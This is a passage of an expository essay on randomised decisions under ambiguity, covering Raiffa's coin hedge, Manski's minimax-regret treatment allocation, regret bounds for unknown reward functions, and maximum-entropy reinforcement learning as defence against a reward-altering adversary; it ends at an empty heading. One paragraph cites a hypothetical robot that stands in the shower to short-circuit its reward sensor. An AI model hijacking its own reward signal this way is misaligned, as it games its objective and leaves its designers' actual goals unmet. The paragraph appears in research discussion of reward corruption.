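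Suppose C contains every probability of green from 0.4 to 0.6. Betting on green scores 0.4, because the worst case is an urn with 40 green balls. Betting on yellow also scores 0.4, because its worst case is an urn with 60 green balls. White scores 0.49 and the coin scores 0.5, so an agent should use the coin if it has one and otherwise bet on white. If C contains every probability from 0 to 1, the scores for green and yellow drop to 0 but the coin still scores 0.5.

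A coin flip between green and yellow scores higher than either bet alone because no single distribution is bad for both. An urn with few green balls has many yellow ones. The score V is therefore not convex, and by Icard's test a random choice can help, though it doesn't always. A coin flip between green and white scores 0.445, halfway between the two bets' own scores of 0.4 and 0.49, because white does equally well under every distribution and so does no better when green does worst.

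Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms reflect this difference. They keep the independence axiom only for mixtures with an act that has the same value in every state, such as the bet on white. For other acts, they require an agent that finds two acts equally good to find an even mixture of them at least as good as either, whereas expected utility theory requires the mixture to be exactly as good. The minimum in V has the same effect as an opponent picking the distribution after seeing the agent's policy, and some penalties in machine learning have this effect on rewards.

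### Two treatments and minimax regret

The economist Charles Manski studies planners who must choose treatments for a whole population. Suppose a health agency has a standard treatment, A, that succeeds in 50% of cases, and a new treatment, B, that succeeds in somewhere between 20% and 90%. The agency has no evidence about where in that range B's true success rate lies.

A Bayesian, who gives every unknown a probability and maximises expected utility, might treat all values in the range as equally likely. B's average success rate is then 0.55, so the Bayesian gives everyone B. A planner who looks only at the worst case gives everyone A, because B's success rate could be as low as 0.2. That planner would still choose A if B's upper limit were 0.99, which seems too cautious.

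Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, recommends *minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. An allocation's regret is how far it falls short of the best one, and the planner picks the allocation whose largest possible regret is smallest. Let x be the share of patients who get B. If B's success rate is 0.9, it is best to give B to everyone, so the regret is 0.4 for each patient on A, or 0.4(1 − x) averaged over all patients. If B's success rate is 0.2, it is best to give B to nobody, and the average regret is 0.3x. Raising x lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at x = 4/7.

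| Allocation | Regret if B succeeds in 0.9 of cases | Regret if B succeeds in 0.2 of cases | Largest regret | Average success if all rates are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Everyone gets B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| About 57% get B | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

In general, if W is the known value of A, and L and U are the lowest and highest possible values of B, the share that should get B is

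(U − W) / (U − L).

When W lies strictly between L and U, either treatment might be better and the share lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a planner who follows this rule always splits the population. The Bayesian expects the split to produce about two fewer successes per hundred patients than giving everyone B, but the split cuts the largest possible regret by more than 40%.

Splitting also produces evidence. In Manski's example from education, a school district knows that its pupils complete 2.7 of the four high school grades on average. It could add a summer programme, after which the average might be anything from 0 to 4. Using the formula, the district puts 1.3/4, or 32.5%, of pupils in the programme. A year later, 90% of those pupils have completed their first grade, so the programme's average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share for the next group of pupils rises to 40%. The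 share then rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, as the district learns that the programme's average is 3.1. A Bayesian who looked ahead might also run a trial, so the value of the evidence is not a reason to prefer minimax regret in particular.

### Splitting a population and tossing a coin for one person

Manski also imagines a disease, x-pox, that infects everyone and kills anyone who goes without effective treatment. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal. If the agency gives each treatment to half the community, exactly half will survive. If it tosses a coin and gives everyone the same treatment, each person again has a one-half chance of surviving, but either everyone lives or everyone dies.

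A single patient can't split her treatment. Her doctor can only toss a coin, which gives much less protection than the split. In the A and B example, if the doctor gives B with probability 4/7, the largest expected regret before the toss is 0.17, the same as for the split. After the toss, the largest regret is 0.4 if the patient gets A and 0.3 if she gets B. In a large population, the figure of 0.17 still holds after every patient has been treated.

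Dividing patients between the two treatments protects the population, and the division need not be random. An agency that gave B to the first 57% of patients in alphabetical order would get the same result, provided that surnames are unrelated to how people respond to treatment. Drawing lots is a good way to ensure that the assignment is unrelated to response, and it gives every patient the same chance of getting B.

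Manski shows that a Bayesian planner may also want to split a population, depending on whether the planner's welfare function is linear. If each extra survivor counts equally, the planner gives everyone the treatment with the higher expected survival rate, except in a tie. But suppose an agency thinks each x-pox treatment is equally likely to work and values a survival rate by its square root, so that losing the whole community is more than twice as bad as losing half. Giving everyone the same treatment is then worth 0.5 on average, even if a coin toss decides which one. Splitting the community in half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so an agency that maximises expected utility will split it. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, finds that minimax regret also leads to a split in many problems where welfare is not linear.

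One objection to splitting is that it treats identical people differently. Manski accepts that democracies usually want people in the same position to receive the same treatment, but points to exceptions such as random tax audits, jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery. He also says that splitting can't work for climate policy. Governments could apply different emissions rules to different firms, but everyone shares one climate, so a bad rule would affect the whole population.

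### Opposed rewards and the half-regret theorem

The same arithmetic applies when the reward function is unknown. Suppose a robot can turn left or right. One candidate reward function gives 1 for left and 0 for right, and the other gives the reverse. The robot has no probabilities for the two candidates. Either fixed choice could have a regret of 1. If the robot flips a fair coin to choose, its expected regret is 0.5 under both candidates, which halves the worst-case expected regret.

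Flipping a coin is best only because the robot has no decent compromise. If it could also go straight ahead for a reward of 0.6 under either candidate, doing so would give it a regret of 0.4 whichever candidate was right. It should then go straight ahead every time, like the household robot that always brings hot chocolate.

With more candidates, even the best random policy may offer little protection. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a machine that tries to infer what a person wants by watching them, without knowing how rational they are. Any behaviour fits at least two explanations. The person may be pursuing a reward function R well, or its exact opposite, −R, as badly as possible. Without some assumption about how people plan, observation can't rule out any reward function.

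Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of policy π when the true reward function is R. If every reward function is possible, then for any policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

In words, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy available. Armstrong and Mindermann credit this theorem to Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves it for an agent whose observed rewards may be wrong in any way.

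The proof pairs each reward function R with its negation, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest total rewards any policy can get under R, and let V be the total that policy π gets. The regret of π is M − V under R. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and π gets −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m for every π, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2. If R is chosen to make M − m as large as possible, M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have.

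If the true reward is either R or its opposite, a coin flip between the best and worst policies for R limits worst-case regret to exactly half the maximum. This may be impossible when any reward function could be the true one. Suppose an agent makes one choice among n actions, and any assignment of rewards between 0 and 1 might be the true one. One assignment gives 1 to the action the agent is least likely to choose and 0 to the rest. The agent chooses that action with probability at most 1/n, so its worst-case regret is at least 1 − 1/n. This bound is 0.5 with two actions and 0.9 with ten. Choosing any one action with certainty has a worst-case regret of 1.

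Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. If any kind of error is possible, the robot has no more reason to distrust the shower reward than the reward it gets for baking cakes. It can do better only if its designers tell it something about how observed rewards relate to true ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine that studies people needs assumptions about what people want or how they plan. A preference for simple explanations isn't enough, because some of the simplest explanations of human behaviour are absurd, such as the idea that people want nothing and just follow a fixed policy.

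### After the coin has landed

In the urn problem, tossing a coin helps only an agent who can commit to the result, because the coin's score of 0.5 applies only before the toss. For the agent who thinks the probability of green lies between 0.4 and 0.6, heads means betting on green. That bet scores 0.4 and white still scores 0.49, so the agent now prefers white. Tails leads to the same problem with yellow. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that such an agent will want to keep tossing the coin and may end up betting on white after all.

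Saito raises a second problem, which concerns how the agent should evaluate the coin in the first place. Raiffa takes each colour of ball in turn and finds a one-half chance of winning. One could just as well take each side of the coin in turn. Heads leads to a bet on green, which scores 0.4, and tails leads to a bet on yellow, which also scores 0.4, so the coin scores 0.4 as well. Saito regards both methods as legitimate, and proposes a formula in which a number δ between 0 and 1 represents how far the agent believes that randomising removes the uncertainty:

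value of the coin = δ × 0.5 + (1 − δ) × 0.4.

With these figures, the agent prefers the coin to white only if δ is above 0.9.

The order of events may affect which method seems natural. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, argues that a coin tossed before the state of the world is settled can protect the agent beforehand but not afterwards, while a coin tossed after the state is settled can protect the agent both beforehand and afterwards. The chance of winning is one half in either order, as long as the coin and the ball don't influence each other. If somebody could choose the ball after seeing the coin, that chance would no longer be guaranteed.

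The difficulty with commitment concerns *dynamic consistency*, the principle that an agent should carry out the plan it judged best at the start. *Randomization and dynamic consistency* (Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger, 2015) proves that a dynamically consistent agent is indifferent to randomising before the state is settled, even if it dislikes ambiguity. The agent may still strictly prefer some random choices made after the state is settled.

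Bade (2016), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, points out that the coin has no connection with the urn, so seeing heads should not change how the agent ranks green against white. But an agent who ranked white above green before the toss has to rank green at least as high as white after it to carry out Raiffa's plan. An expected utility maximiser never faces this conflict. Bade also shows that if an agent who dislikes ambiguity carries out every such plan, its behaviour can't be distinguished from a Bayesian's. Kuzmics had already reached a similar result for people who can randomise and commit.

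These results weaken the case for the coin as an alternative to expected utility. An agent who can't commit gets no lasting protection from the coin, and an agent who can commit ends up choosing as some expected utility maximiser would. Hill (2020) disputes the premise in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, and argues that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that under a better definition it doesn't conflict with departures from expected utility.

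People who dislike ambiguity don't reliably follow dynamic consistency. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between bets on an urn before and after receiving a signal about it. They tested both dynamic consistency and *consequentialism*, the principle that only outcomes still possible should affect a choice. Most participants who were neutral about ambiguity satisfied both principles, but most of those who disliked it violated at least one, more often dynamic consistency.

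### What Bayesians reply

A Bayesian can say that green and yellow should each have a probability of one half even though no probabilities are given, because nothing distinguishes the two. Green, yellow and the coin are then equally good, and all are better than white.

The reply is similar for the two treatments. Suppose a planner assigns probability 3/7 to B succeeding in 90% of cases and 4/7 to B succeeding in 20%. B's expected success rate is then 50%, the same as A's, so every allocation is equally good, including the minimax-regret allocation, which gives B to 57% of patients. A Bayesian with these beliefs could therefore accept that allocation, but the beliefs are odd. If A succeeded in 60% of cases instead of 50%, the probability that B succeeds in 90% of cases would have to rise from 3/7 to 4/7 to keep the two treatments level, even though A's success rate tells the planner nothing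 about B's.

Minimax regret can also reverse a choice when a new option is added, even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose that B's success rate is either 0.9 or 0.2 and the agency must give everyone the same treatment. It picks B, whose largest regret is 0.3, over A, whose largest regret is 0.4. Suppose there is also a treatment C that always works if B's rate is 0.2 and never works if B's rate is 0.9. C raises the best available success rate to 1 when B's rate is 0.2, so the largest regrets become 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.9 for C, and the agency switches from B to A.

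When evidence is scarce, a small change in a Bayesian planner's estimate can reverse the decision. A planner who puts B's average at 0.51 gives it to everyone, and one who puts it at 0.49 gives it to nobody, although neither could defend a difference of 0.02. Under minimax regret, the allocation changes more gradually. If B's upper limit rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the share of patients who get it rises from 57% to 60%. Everitt and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent can also have nearly the largest regret possible when it tries to correct for errors in its rewards, even under strong simplifying assumptions.

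The case for spreading the risk is therefore strongest when a planner can divide a population and has only upper and lower limits to go on. For a single choice, the case for tossing a coin depends on judging the whole plan before the toss. That suits a designer who can write a program that will act on the result, but it is less convincing for a person who can still change their mind after the toss.

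### Do people randomise on purpose?

People often give different answers when they face the same choice twice. They may be making mistakes, their tastes may have changed, or they may want to vary their answers. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Participants chose between lotteries with known probabilities. In the first part, some questions came up several times, far apart and without warning. In the second part, the same question appeared three times in a row, and participants knew this in advance. A large majority gave varying answers in both parts. Forgetfulness or a change of taste can hardly explain the second result, since the repeats were immediate.

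For some questions, participants could also pay a small fee to have a simulated coin choose the lottery for them. An expected utility maximiser might toss a free coin to break a tie, but would never pay for one. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker ran a similar experiment with a free coin, and 53% of their participants used it. When they instead asked people to choose twice from the same options, 28% chose differently the second time.

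Ties don't seem to account for this behaviour. In *Ranges of Randomization*, a later experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva gave people a list of choices between a fixed option and one whose value gradually changed. People who randomised only to break ties would do so at a single point on the list, but most participants randomised in most of the questions, over a very large range of values. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the original finding and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load explained it. People tended to randomise when the lotteries' most noticeable features favoured different options, for example when the two differed in their chances of a very good or very bad result. But not all random choice is a hedge. People who guess repeatedly at uneven odds often vary their guesses in proportion to those odds, which psychologists call probability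 matching.

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2012) offers a theory of why someone might randomise on purpose. The person considers every lottery they could create by mixing the available options, and picks the one with the best overall distribution of prizes. They don't enjoy randomising for its own sake. In one version of the theory, they have several utility functions and are unsure which to use. For each function, they work out the guaranteed sum of money that would be as good as the lottery, and they value the lottery at the smallest of these sums. If two lotteries have the same value but their smallest sums come from different utility functions, a mixture of the two is better than either. The logic is the same as for Raiffa's coin, except that the person is unsure about their own tastes rather than about an urn.

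Removing an option can help distinguish hedging from random mistakes or changing tastes. Most models of random choice imply that removing one option never makes people less likely to choose another, but someone who is hedging can break this rule. In the urn problem, an agent with a coin bets on green half the time. If the experimenter removes the bet on yellow, green is no longer part of a hedge, and the agent always bets on white. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that such violations must occur whenever people randomise to hedge.

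Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people see the point of Raiffa's coin, using students in California. Each student made a single bet for $10. Some could choose only white, green or yellow, while others could also let the experimenter toss a coin to choose between green and yellow. Before choosing, some students watched two short videos. One explained that the coin wins half the time whichever ball comes up, and the other that the chance of winning is unknown whichever way the coin lands.

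| | No videos | Both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on white, no coin on offer | 45% | 58% |
| Bet on white, coin on offer | 37% | 23% |
| Chose the coin, when on offer | 26% | 55% |

Without the videos, more than a third of the students who could have had the coin's 50% chance took white's 49%. They probably didn't understand the coin, since the videos doubled the share who chose it without adding any facts about the bets. After both videos, 23% of students bet on white when the coin was on offer, compared with 58% when it wasn't. That gap is too large to be chance, although the researchers decided to test for it only after seeing the data. It suggests that some people want a hedge but need somebody else to hold them to it. The rise from 45% to 58% among students without a coin could easily be chance.

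Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, tested whether the order of events matters, as Saito's argument implies. More than 400 people chose between a bag with one red and one blue chip, which paid €10 for a correct bet, and a bag with two chips of unknown colours, which paid €10.20. About half of those who made a single bet chose the known bag despite its lower prize. In other groups, people chose one bag for a bet on red and one for a bet on blue, which could be the same bag, and a die decided which choice counted. Someone who picked the unknown bag both times got Raiffa's hedge from the die. Only 25% to 29% of people in these groups chose the known bag both times, so about half of the people who disliked ambiguity seem to have used the die as a hedge. It made little difference whether the experimenters rolled the die before people chose or after the chips had been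 drawn. In a follow-up study, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after rolling the die. In theory the hedge should then have stopped working, but the die still reduced the preference for the known bag.

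## Rewards chosen by an adversary

Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent judges each act by the least favourable of several probability distributions. An agent can likewise judge a policy by its lowest expected reward under several altered versions of its reward function. Many machine learning engineers build agents that do this, often without intending to, when they use *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*, which maximises the expected reward plus an entropy bonus. For a single choice, the policy that maximises this sum is the softmax policy.

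Engineers usually justify the entropy bonus by its practical effects, such as better exploration and smoother training. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, found these reasons incomplete. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce random policies, and making an objective smoother doesn't explain why it is the right objective. Many researchers also train with the bonus but remove the randomness before testing the policy, which suggests that the random policy was not their aim. Eysenbach and Levine looked for problems that the random policy solves and identified two, a repeated search for a hidden goal and a game against an opponent who chooses the reward.

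### An opponent who predicts the agent

Their theorem about this game extends a 2004 forecasting result by Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q(x) to each possible result x of a random draw, and loses −log q(x) when x comes up. The loss is 0.11 if the forecaster thought the result 90% likely, and 2.30 if they thought it 10% likely. Their average loss is lowest when q is the true distribution, and that minimum is the distribution's entropy. The distribution with the highest entropy is therefore the hardest to forecast.

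In Eysenbach and Levine's version, the opponent forecasts the agent's actions. If the opponent gives action a in situation s the probability q(a | s), the agent's reward for that action becomes

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − log q(a | s).

The agent thus gets extra reward for actions that the opponent thought unlikely. An opponent who knows the policy π does best to forecast it exactly, and the average extra reward is then the entropy of π. So for every policy,

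expected reward + entropy = the lowest expected reward under any r′ of this form.

An agent that maximises the left side also maximises the right side, so it follows the maximin rule applied to altered rewards. In a task with many steps, each side is a sum over the steps.

### The two-armed bandit

The adversary's options are easier to see if the agent pays a KL penalty for departing from a uniform base policy instead of receiving an entropy bonus. The best policy is the same, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which altered rewards correspond to this penalty. The adversary may subtract an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action, where a negative Δ(a) raises the reward, as long as

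Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

Here π₀ is the base policy and β is the weight of the penalty.

Eysenbach and Levine's example is a *two-armed bandit*, a slot machine with two arms to choose from. Arm 1 has a reward of 2 and arm 2 a reward of 1. With a uniform base policy and a penalty of weight 1, the condition becomes exp(Δ(1)) + exp(Δ(2)) ≤ 2. The adversary may leave both rewards unchanged or raise them, but it may lower one only if it raises the other by more. For example, to lower arm 1's reward by 0.38, it must raise arm 2's by at least 0.62. However much it raises arm 2's reward, it cannot lower arm 1's by more than log 2, or about 0.69.

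The softmax policy picks arm 1 with probability e²/(e² + e), or 0.73. The worst permitted change lowers arm 1's reward from 2 to 1.62 and raises arm 2's from 1 to 1.62, so the agent's expected reward is 1.62 whichever arm it picks.

| Policy | Expected reward as given | KL penalty | Guaranteed expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Arm 1 with probability 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
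| Softmax (arm 1 with probability 0.73) | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| Fair coin | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Always arm 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

In each row, the guarantee is the expected reward minus the penalty. If the agent always picks arm 1, the adversary can lower that arm's reward by nearly 0.69 and offset the cut with a huge increase to arm 2, which the agent never picks. If the agent picks by flipping a fair coin, the adversary can do no better than leave the rewards alone, because it would have to add more to one arm than it took from the other.

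If the rewards are correct, an expected utility maximiser picks arm 1 every time and gets 2. The softmax policy gets 0.27 less in expectation, but its guarantee is 0.31 higher.

### How a penalty becomes an adversary

The proof for a single choice is short. For any policy π and any permitted change Δ,

Σₐ π(a) Δ(a)/β − KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log[π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) / π(a)] ≤ log Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 0.

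The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the second is the condition on the adversary. The adversary therefore can't reduce the expected reward by more than β times the KL divergence. It achieves exactly that reduction with

Δ(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

This change lowers the reward for actions the agent takes more often than the base policy would, and raises it for the rest.

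Ortega and Lee (2014) had already described such a game in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Their agent chooses its policy first. An imaginary adversary then subtracts an amount from each of the agent's payoffs, and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with those amounts. They proved that when the agent plays its best policy, the adversary's best response makes all actions equally good for the agent. This indifference is a known property of a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

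Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the argument to every concave objective. They describe a policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. The expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so its graph is a plane. A concave objective, such as expected reward plus entropy, curves downwards, and at every point it equals the lowest of its tangent planes. Each tangent plane is the expected reward under some altered reward function r′, plus a constant. They interpret the constant as a penalty on the adversary for choosing r′. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as playing against an adversary who can choose any reward function but incurs its penalty.

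A flat objective is its own only tangent plane, so the adversary can't change anything. Ortega and Lee point out that maximising plain expected utility corresponds to facing an adversary with no power. The agent behaves as if its reward function were certainly correct.

Husain and colleagues also proved that the policy is optimal in the ordinary sense for the worst-case reward. This result only partly reconciles the policy with expected utility theory. In the bandit, the worst-case reward is 1.62 for both arms, so every policy is optimal for it, including always picking arm 1. An expected utility maximiser facing those rewards would have no reason to choose the probability 0.73 over any other. The agent chooses 0.73 because of how the adversary would respond to a different probability.

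### Before the draw or after it

The adversary may know the policy's probabilities, but it must fix the rewards before the agent draws an arm. If it could choose after the draw, it would subtract 0.69 from the reward of whichever arm was drawn. The softmax policy would then yield 1.73 − 0.69 = 1.04, while always picking arm 1 would still yield 1.31. Against such an adversary, a random policy guarantees only the weighted average of what each arm guarantees when always picked, so by Icard's test randomising can't help.

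Randomising is also unnecessary if the agent sees the altered rewards before it chooses. The adversary's best move is still to make both arms worth 1.62, because any other permitted change would leave at least one arm worth more, so the agent can pick either arm. Randomising helps only when the agent must commit to a policy without knowing the true rewards and the reward errors don't depend on which arm it draws.

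A programming mistake usually meets both conditions. The programmer makes it before the agent acts and can't know how the agent's random draws will turn out. The guarantee holds for every permitted error, so it applies even when no one is hostile.

Even then, some penalties lead to a fixed choice. Brekelmans and colleagues consider two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and replace the KL divergence with ½(Σₐ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1). With a uniform base policy and a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy always takes the first action. The worst permitted change lowers that action's reward to 1.05 and raises the other's to 0.95, so the agent has no reason to switch or mix. The best defence against a reward-altering adversary can therefore be random or fixed, depending on which changes the adversary can make.

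### Is the original reward in the protected set?

The *robust set* is the collection of altered rewards that the guarantee covers. In the entropy version, every reward in this set is at least as high as the original, because −log q is never negative when the list of actions is finite. The softmax policy in the bandit has a guarantee of 2.31, although it earns only 1.73 on the original rewards. The theorem still holds because the original rewards are not in the set. To leave both rewards unchanged, the opponent would have to give each arm a probability of 1, but the two probabilities must sum to 1.

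Eysenbach and Levine (2021) warned in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that maximum entropy RL is not robust with respect to its own training reward. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, an appendix to that paper also concludes that a larger entropy bonus may make a policy less robust, because it shrinks the set of rewards the adversary can choose from.

Brekelmans and colleagues traced both conclusions to a constant. With n actions, a policy's entropy is log n minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy. The constant log n has no effect on which policy is best, but it raises the guarantee and every reward in the set by the same amount. In the bandit, taking log 2 away from 2.31 leaves 1.62. The original rewards are now in the set, since Δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly. The set also grows when the penalty gets heavier, as the bandit shows:

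| Penalty weight β | Softmax probability of arm 1 | Most that arm 1 can lose | Guarantee from softmax | Guarantee from always picking arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.07 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 6.93 | 1.51 | −4.93 |

The KL version is more useful to a designer, who needs to know what happens if some rewards are lower than they look. The entropy version covers only errors that leave every reward at least as high as it looked. But both versions describe the same policy, with the same performance under any particular reward function, so the dispute is about which guarantee to attach to it. Including the original reward in the set also guarantees only that the softmax policy gets at least 1.62 on the original rewards, where always picking arm 1 gets 2.

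### What the experiments tested

In their 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine tested the softmax rule on ten randomly generated bandits with five arms each. The agent received only a noisy reward for the arm it had just picked, and had to estimate the rest. They scored the agent by its expected reward under the worst reward function in the robust set, as a fraction of the best possible score. The softmax agent converged to the best possible score. They also tested fictitious play, an older method that alternates between finding the best policy against past rewards and the worst reward against past policies. Fictitious play failed unless it also received noisy rewards for the arms it hadn't picked.

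The 2021 paper reports a similar test on four simulated control tasks. Maximum entropy learning and ordinary reinforcement learning both did well on the original reward, but only the maximum entropy policies did well on the worst-case reward, r(s, a) − log π(a | s). The average of this worst-case reward is the average original reward plus the policy's entropy, which is what maximum entropy learning maximises. The maximum entropy policies' success therefore confirms that the training worked, but it is weak evidence about how they would handle the mistakes designers really make.

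Brekelmans and colleagues used a small grid world to show what the adversary does over many steps. An agent gets a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the worst permitted change lowers the reward for moving to the pill and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. A heavier penalty protected the agent against larger changes but lowered the value it could guarantee, and with a light penalty the agent hardly randomised. After the worst change, all actions in a given square were equally good once future rewards were included, as the theory predicts. The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how the agent would cope with errors from other sources.

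Eysenbach and Levine's tests with physical changes depend less on the formula. In one, they trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum entropy policy had learned many routes and often got past. In another, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the maximum entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did.

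Adding random noise to an ordinary policy didn't have the same effect. In a navigation task, noise helped the agent get around a new obstacle but also pushed it into areas with large penalties. The maximum entropy policy randomised little near those areas and more elsewhere.

These tests changed the environment but not the reward. Eysenbach and Levine prove a theorem about changes in the environment, but it requires training on a more pessimistic reward, which uses the logarithm of the original and adds a term for how unpredictable the environment is. They also found that policies were robust only when the entropy bonus was fairly large.

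### The cost of deliberation

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) derives the softmax policy without an adversary. Its agent can evaluate any option it examines but has too many to examine them all, like someone looking for the longest straw in a huge, disordered pile. The agent could weigh the benefits of further search against the effort required, but that calculation would also take effort, as would deciding how much effort to put into it. The paper avoids this regress by assuming that the agent searches until it runs out of time. To an observer, the agent then looks as if it had been maximising utility minus some penalty for deliberation.

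Ortega and colleagues work out this cost by treating deliberation as a random search, in which the agent keeps drawing from a starting set until it hits a target. If the target makes up a fraction p of the set, the search takes 1/p draws on average. They require the cost to depend only on p, vary continuously with it, and fall as p rises. They also require the costs of successive stages to add up, so that two successive cuts to a tenth of the options cost the same as one cut to a hundredth. Only a positive multiple of −log p meets these requirements. For an agent that begins with choice probabilities π₀ and ends with π, this leads back to the objective that the softmax policy maximises, which is expected utility minus β times the KL divergence.

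The agent can follow the softmax policy without calculating the policy's probabilities. It draws an option from π₀ and accepts it with probability exp((U − U\*)/β), where U is the option's utility and U\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the bandit with β = 1, the agent tosses a fair coin to pick an arm. It always accepts arm 1 and accepts arm 2 with probability 0.37. It ends up with arm 1 in 73% of cases and needs 1.46 tosses on average.

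With two arms, it would be simpler to look at both, but the number of draws depends on how common good options are and doesn't grow with the total number of options. Ortega and colleagues simulated a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. By their formula, an agent with β = 0.1 looks at about 19 of them on average and ends up with a utility of about 0.89. Picking one at random would yield 0.33 on average.

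Drawing options in random order prevents anyone from predicting the search order and putting the good options last. Accepting options at random is harder to justify, because an agent that looked at 19 random options and took the best would get about 0.90, slightly more than the softmax agent, though it would have to remember the best option so far.

The formula is the same in both derivations, but β means something different in each. A faster computer should lower β and make the agent less random if β represents how hard it is to search, but it should have no effect on β if β represents how wrong the reward might be. A designer who sets β to suit the hardware therefore has no reason to expect the right amount of protection against errors in the reward.

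### Errors the penalty doesn't cover

Suppose the reward for arm 1 leaves out a cost, while the reward for arm 2 is correct. No value of β puts this error in the robust set, because the adversary can lower one reward only by raising another. If the true reward of arm 1 is −20, the softmax policy with β = 1 has an expected reward of −14.35, while always picking arm 2 yields 1. The same problem arises with small errors. If arm 1 is really worth 2 − x, always picking arm 1 is best when x is below 1, and always picking arm 2 is best when x is above 1. The softmax policy never does better than always picking the better arm. A designer who can assign probabilities to different values of x should therefore pick the same arm every time.

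The condition on the adversary also implies that it cannot lower the base policy's expected reward, because exp(x) is at least 1 + x. The guarantee therefore assumes that the base policy is at least as good as it appears. That may be reasonable if the base policy copies people who do the task well, but it is harder to justify if the policy picks uniformly from a list of actions, some of which may be harmful in ways the reward leaves out.

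A uniform base policy depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the slot machine has two identical levers for arm 1 and one for arm 2, a uniform choice of lever picks arm 1 two thirds of the time. The softmax probability of arm 1 then rises from 0.73 to 0.84, with no new information about the rewards. In Ortega and colleagues' theory, splitting an option makes no difference as long as the parts' prior probabilities add up to the original option's, but the designer has to choose a base policy that meets this condition.

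The protection disappears if engineers use the random policy only for training. In the bandit, replacing the softmax policy with its most probable action lowers the guarantee from 1.62 to 1.31.

The worst permitted change lowers the reward for actions that the agent now favours more than the base policy does. It is plausible that the original reward overrates these actions, because an agent that seeks high scores will tend to find scores that are too high. This is one reason why engineers use KL penalties in training language models. But the exact trade-off between lowering one reward and raising another comes from the mathematics of the penalty, not from a study of real reward functions and their mistakes. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their robust sets differ from the ones engineers normally use in robust control, and that maximum entropy policies may not be robust to those.

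A designer can also start by specifying a set of possible reward errors and then derive the matching penalty, as Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor showed in 2021. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that their own set of errors for the KL penalty is larger than the one Derman, Geist and Mannor pair with it and has a different shape, although both lead to the same objective. The penalty therefore does not identify a unique set of errors. Starting from the errors makes more sense for a designer who knows something about how the reward could be wrong. The resulting policy may or may not be random.

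## Repeated search for an unknown goal, and choice with little memory

The other problem that Eysenbach and Levine identified for the softmax policy has no adversary. A cookie is in one of two jars, and an agent looks in one jar at a time until it finds the cookie, but it can't remember where it has already looked. Choosing a jar at random each time takes fewer tries on average than always choosing the same jar. Icard argues that limited memory makes randomness useful in many other decisions too.

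### The two jars

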